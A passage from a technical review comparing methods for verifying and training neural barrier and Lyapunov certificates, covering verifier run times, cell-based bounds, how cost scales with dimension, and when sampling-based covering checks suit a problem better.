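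Wei and colleagues also tested other verifiers. On the pendulum's decrease condition, dReal exceeded its one-hour limit in two of four trials, while their own program took less than a second. α,β-CROWN took 4 seconds on that condition but returned invalid numbers on the decrease conditions of most other systems, so we can't tell from these tests how tight its bounds would have been there. On the robot arm conditions it could evaluate, α,β-CROWN took about as long as their program.

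### Training barriers on whole cells

Kranzlmüller and colleagues use cell bounds during training. They propagate zonotopes, symmetric polytopes that a linear layer maps exactly to other zonotopes. Their continuous-time barrier condition applies only where B(x) = 0, so the program repeatedly splits the domain, discards parts where B cannot be zero, and checks the direction of motion only on the sets that remain.

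The tests covered 13 systems with two to nine state variables, with ten training runs on each from different random starting weights. Every run produced a proof, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. The method was faster than FOSSIL on nine systems and slower on four. On one system with eight variables, it took 1 second and FOSSIL took 48, but on a system with two variables and exponential terms, it took 19 seconds and FOSSIL took 0.1.

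The slowest system had two variables, while the nine-dimensional one took about a second, so these times do not show how the method scales with dimension alone. Success also depended on choosing a suitable network. On a four-dimensional linear system, a network with a single linear layer succeeded in every run, but two deeper networks succeeded in only 30 to 90 percent of runs, depending on how finely the program split the domain. The single-layer network never succeeded on the exponential system. The paper's polynomial complexity result covers one training step with a given number of sets, and that number can grow exponentially with dimension.

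### Cell methods in high dimensions

With better bounds, the number of cells grows more slowly but still exponentially with the number of state variables, n. In Wei and colleagues' worst-case analysis for smooth conditions, reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 multiplies the number of cells by 100^n with Lipschitz bounds and by 10^n with second-order bounds. Their decrease check took 13 seconds with four state variables, 8 minutes with six and 9.5 hours with eight. The three systems differ in more than dimension, but these times suggest that the check would often take too long with ten or twelve variables.

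Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, measured how small the cells may have to be. They used CROWN bounds to check an obstacle-avoidance barrier that depends on four coordinates relative to the obstacle. The bounds certified 35.1 percent of randomly placed cells with side 0.1 and 99.6 percent with side 0.00125. Covering the whole domain with a uniform grid of the smaller cells would take about 10^14 of them, so Bhave and Khound checked 2,500 random placements instead and reported a statistical result. Branch and bound would need fewer cells because it could keep the large ones that pass, but it still could not certify the whole domain, since about 0.04 percent of sampled points broke the condition. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, they checked only individual states.

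### When a covering check is the better choice

The strongest reason to use a covering check is still that it needs no formula for the dynamics. A simulator may call compiled code or look up values in a table, and a physical machine provides only measurements.

Covering checks also need no special solver, can be split among any number of processors, and are simple to implement, which makes errors easier to find. Larger networks are less of a problem too, because each check takes only one ordinary evaluation of the network. Linear bound propagation may need a separate backward calculation for each hidden layer, and exact solvers may have to consider many combinations of active units. However, a large network can still have a loose Lipschitz bound, which increases the number of samples needed.

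These advantages may outweigh the extra samples when there are two state variables and ample slack. Cell bounds are usually better when there are four or more variables and the formulas are known, particularly if the functions are smooth.

Some systems fall between these cases because the engineer has an approximate formula. Zhou, Quartz and colleagues can then verify the certificate for every system within a known error of the model. Wei and colleagues do the same by treating the error as a bounded disturbance. Both proofs rely on the error bound being correct.
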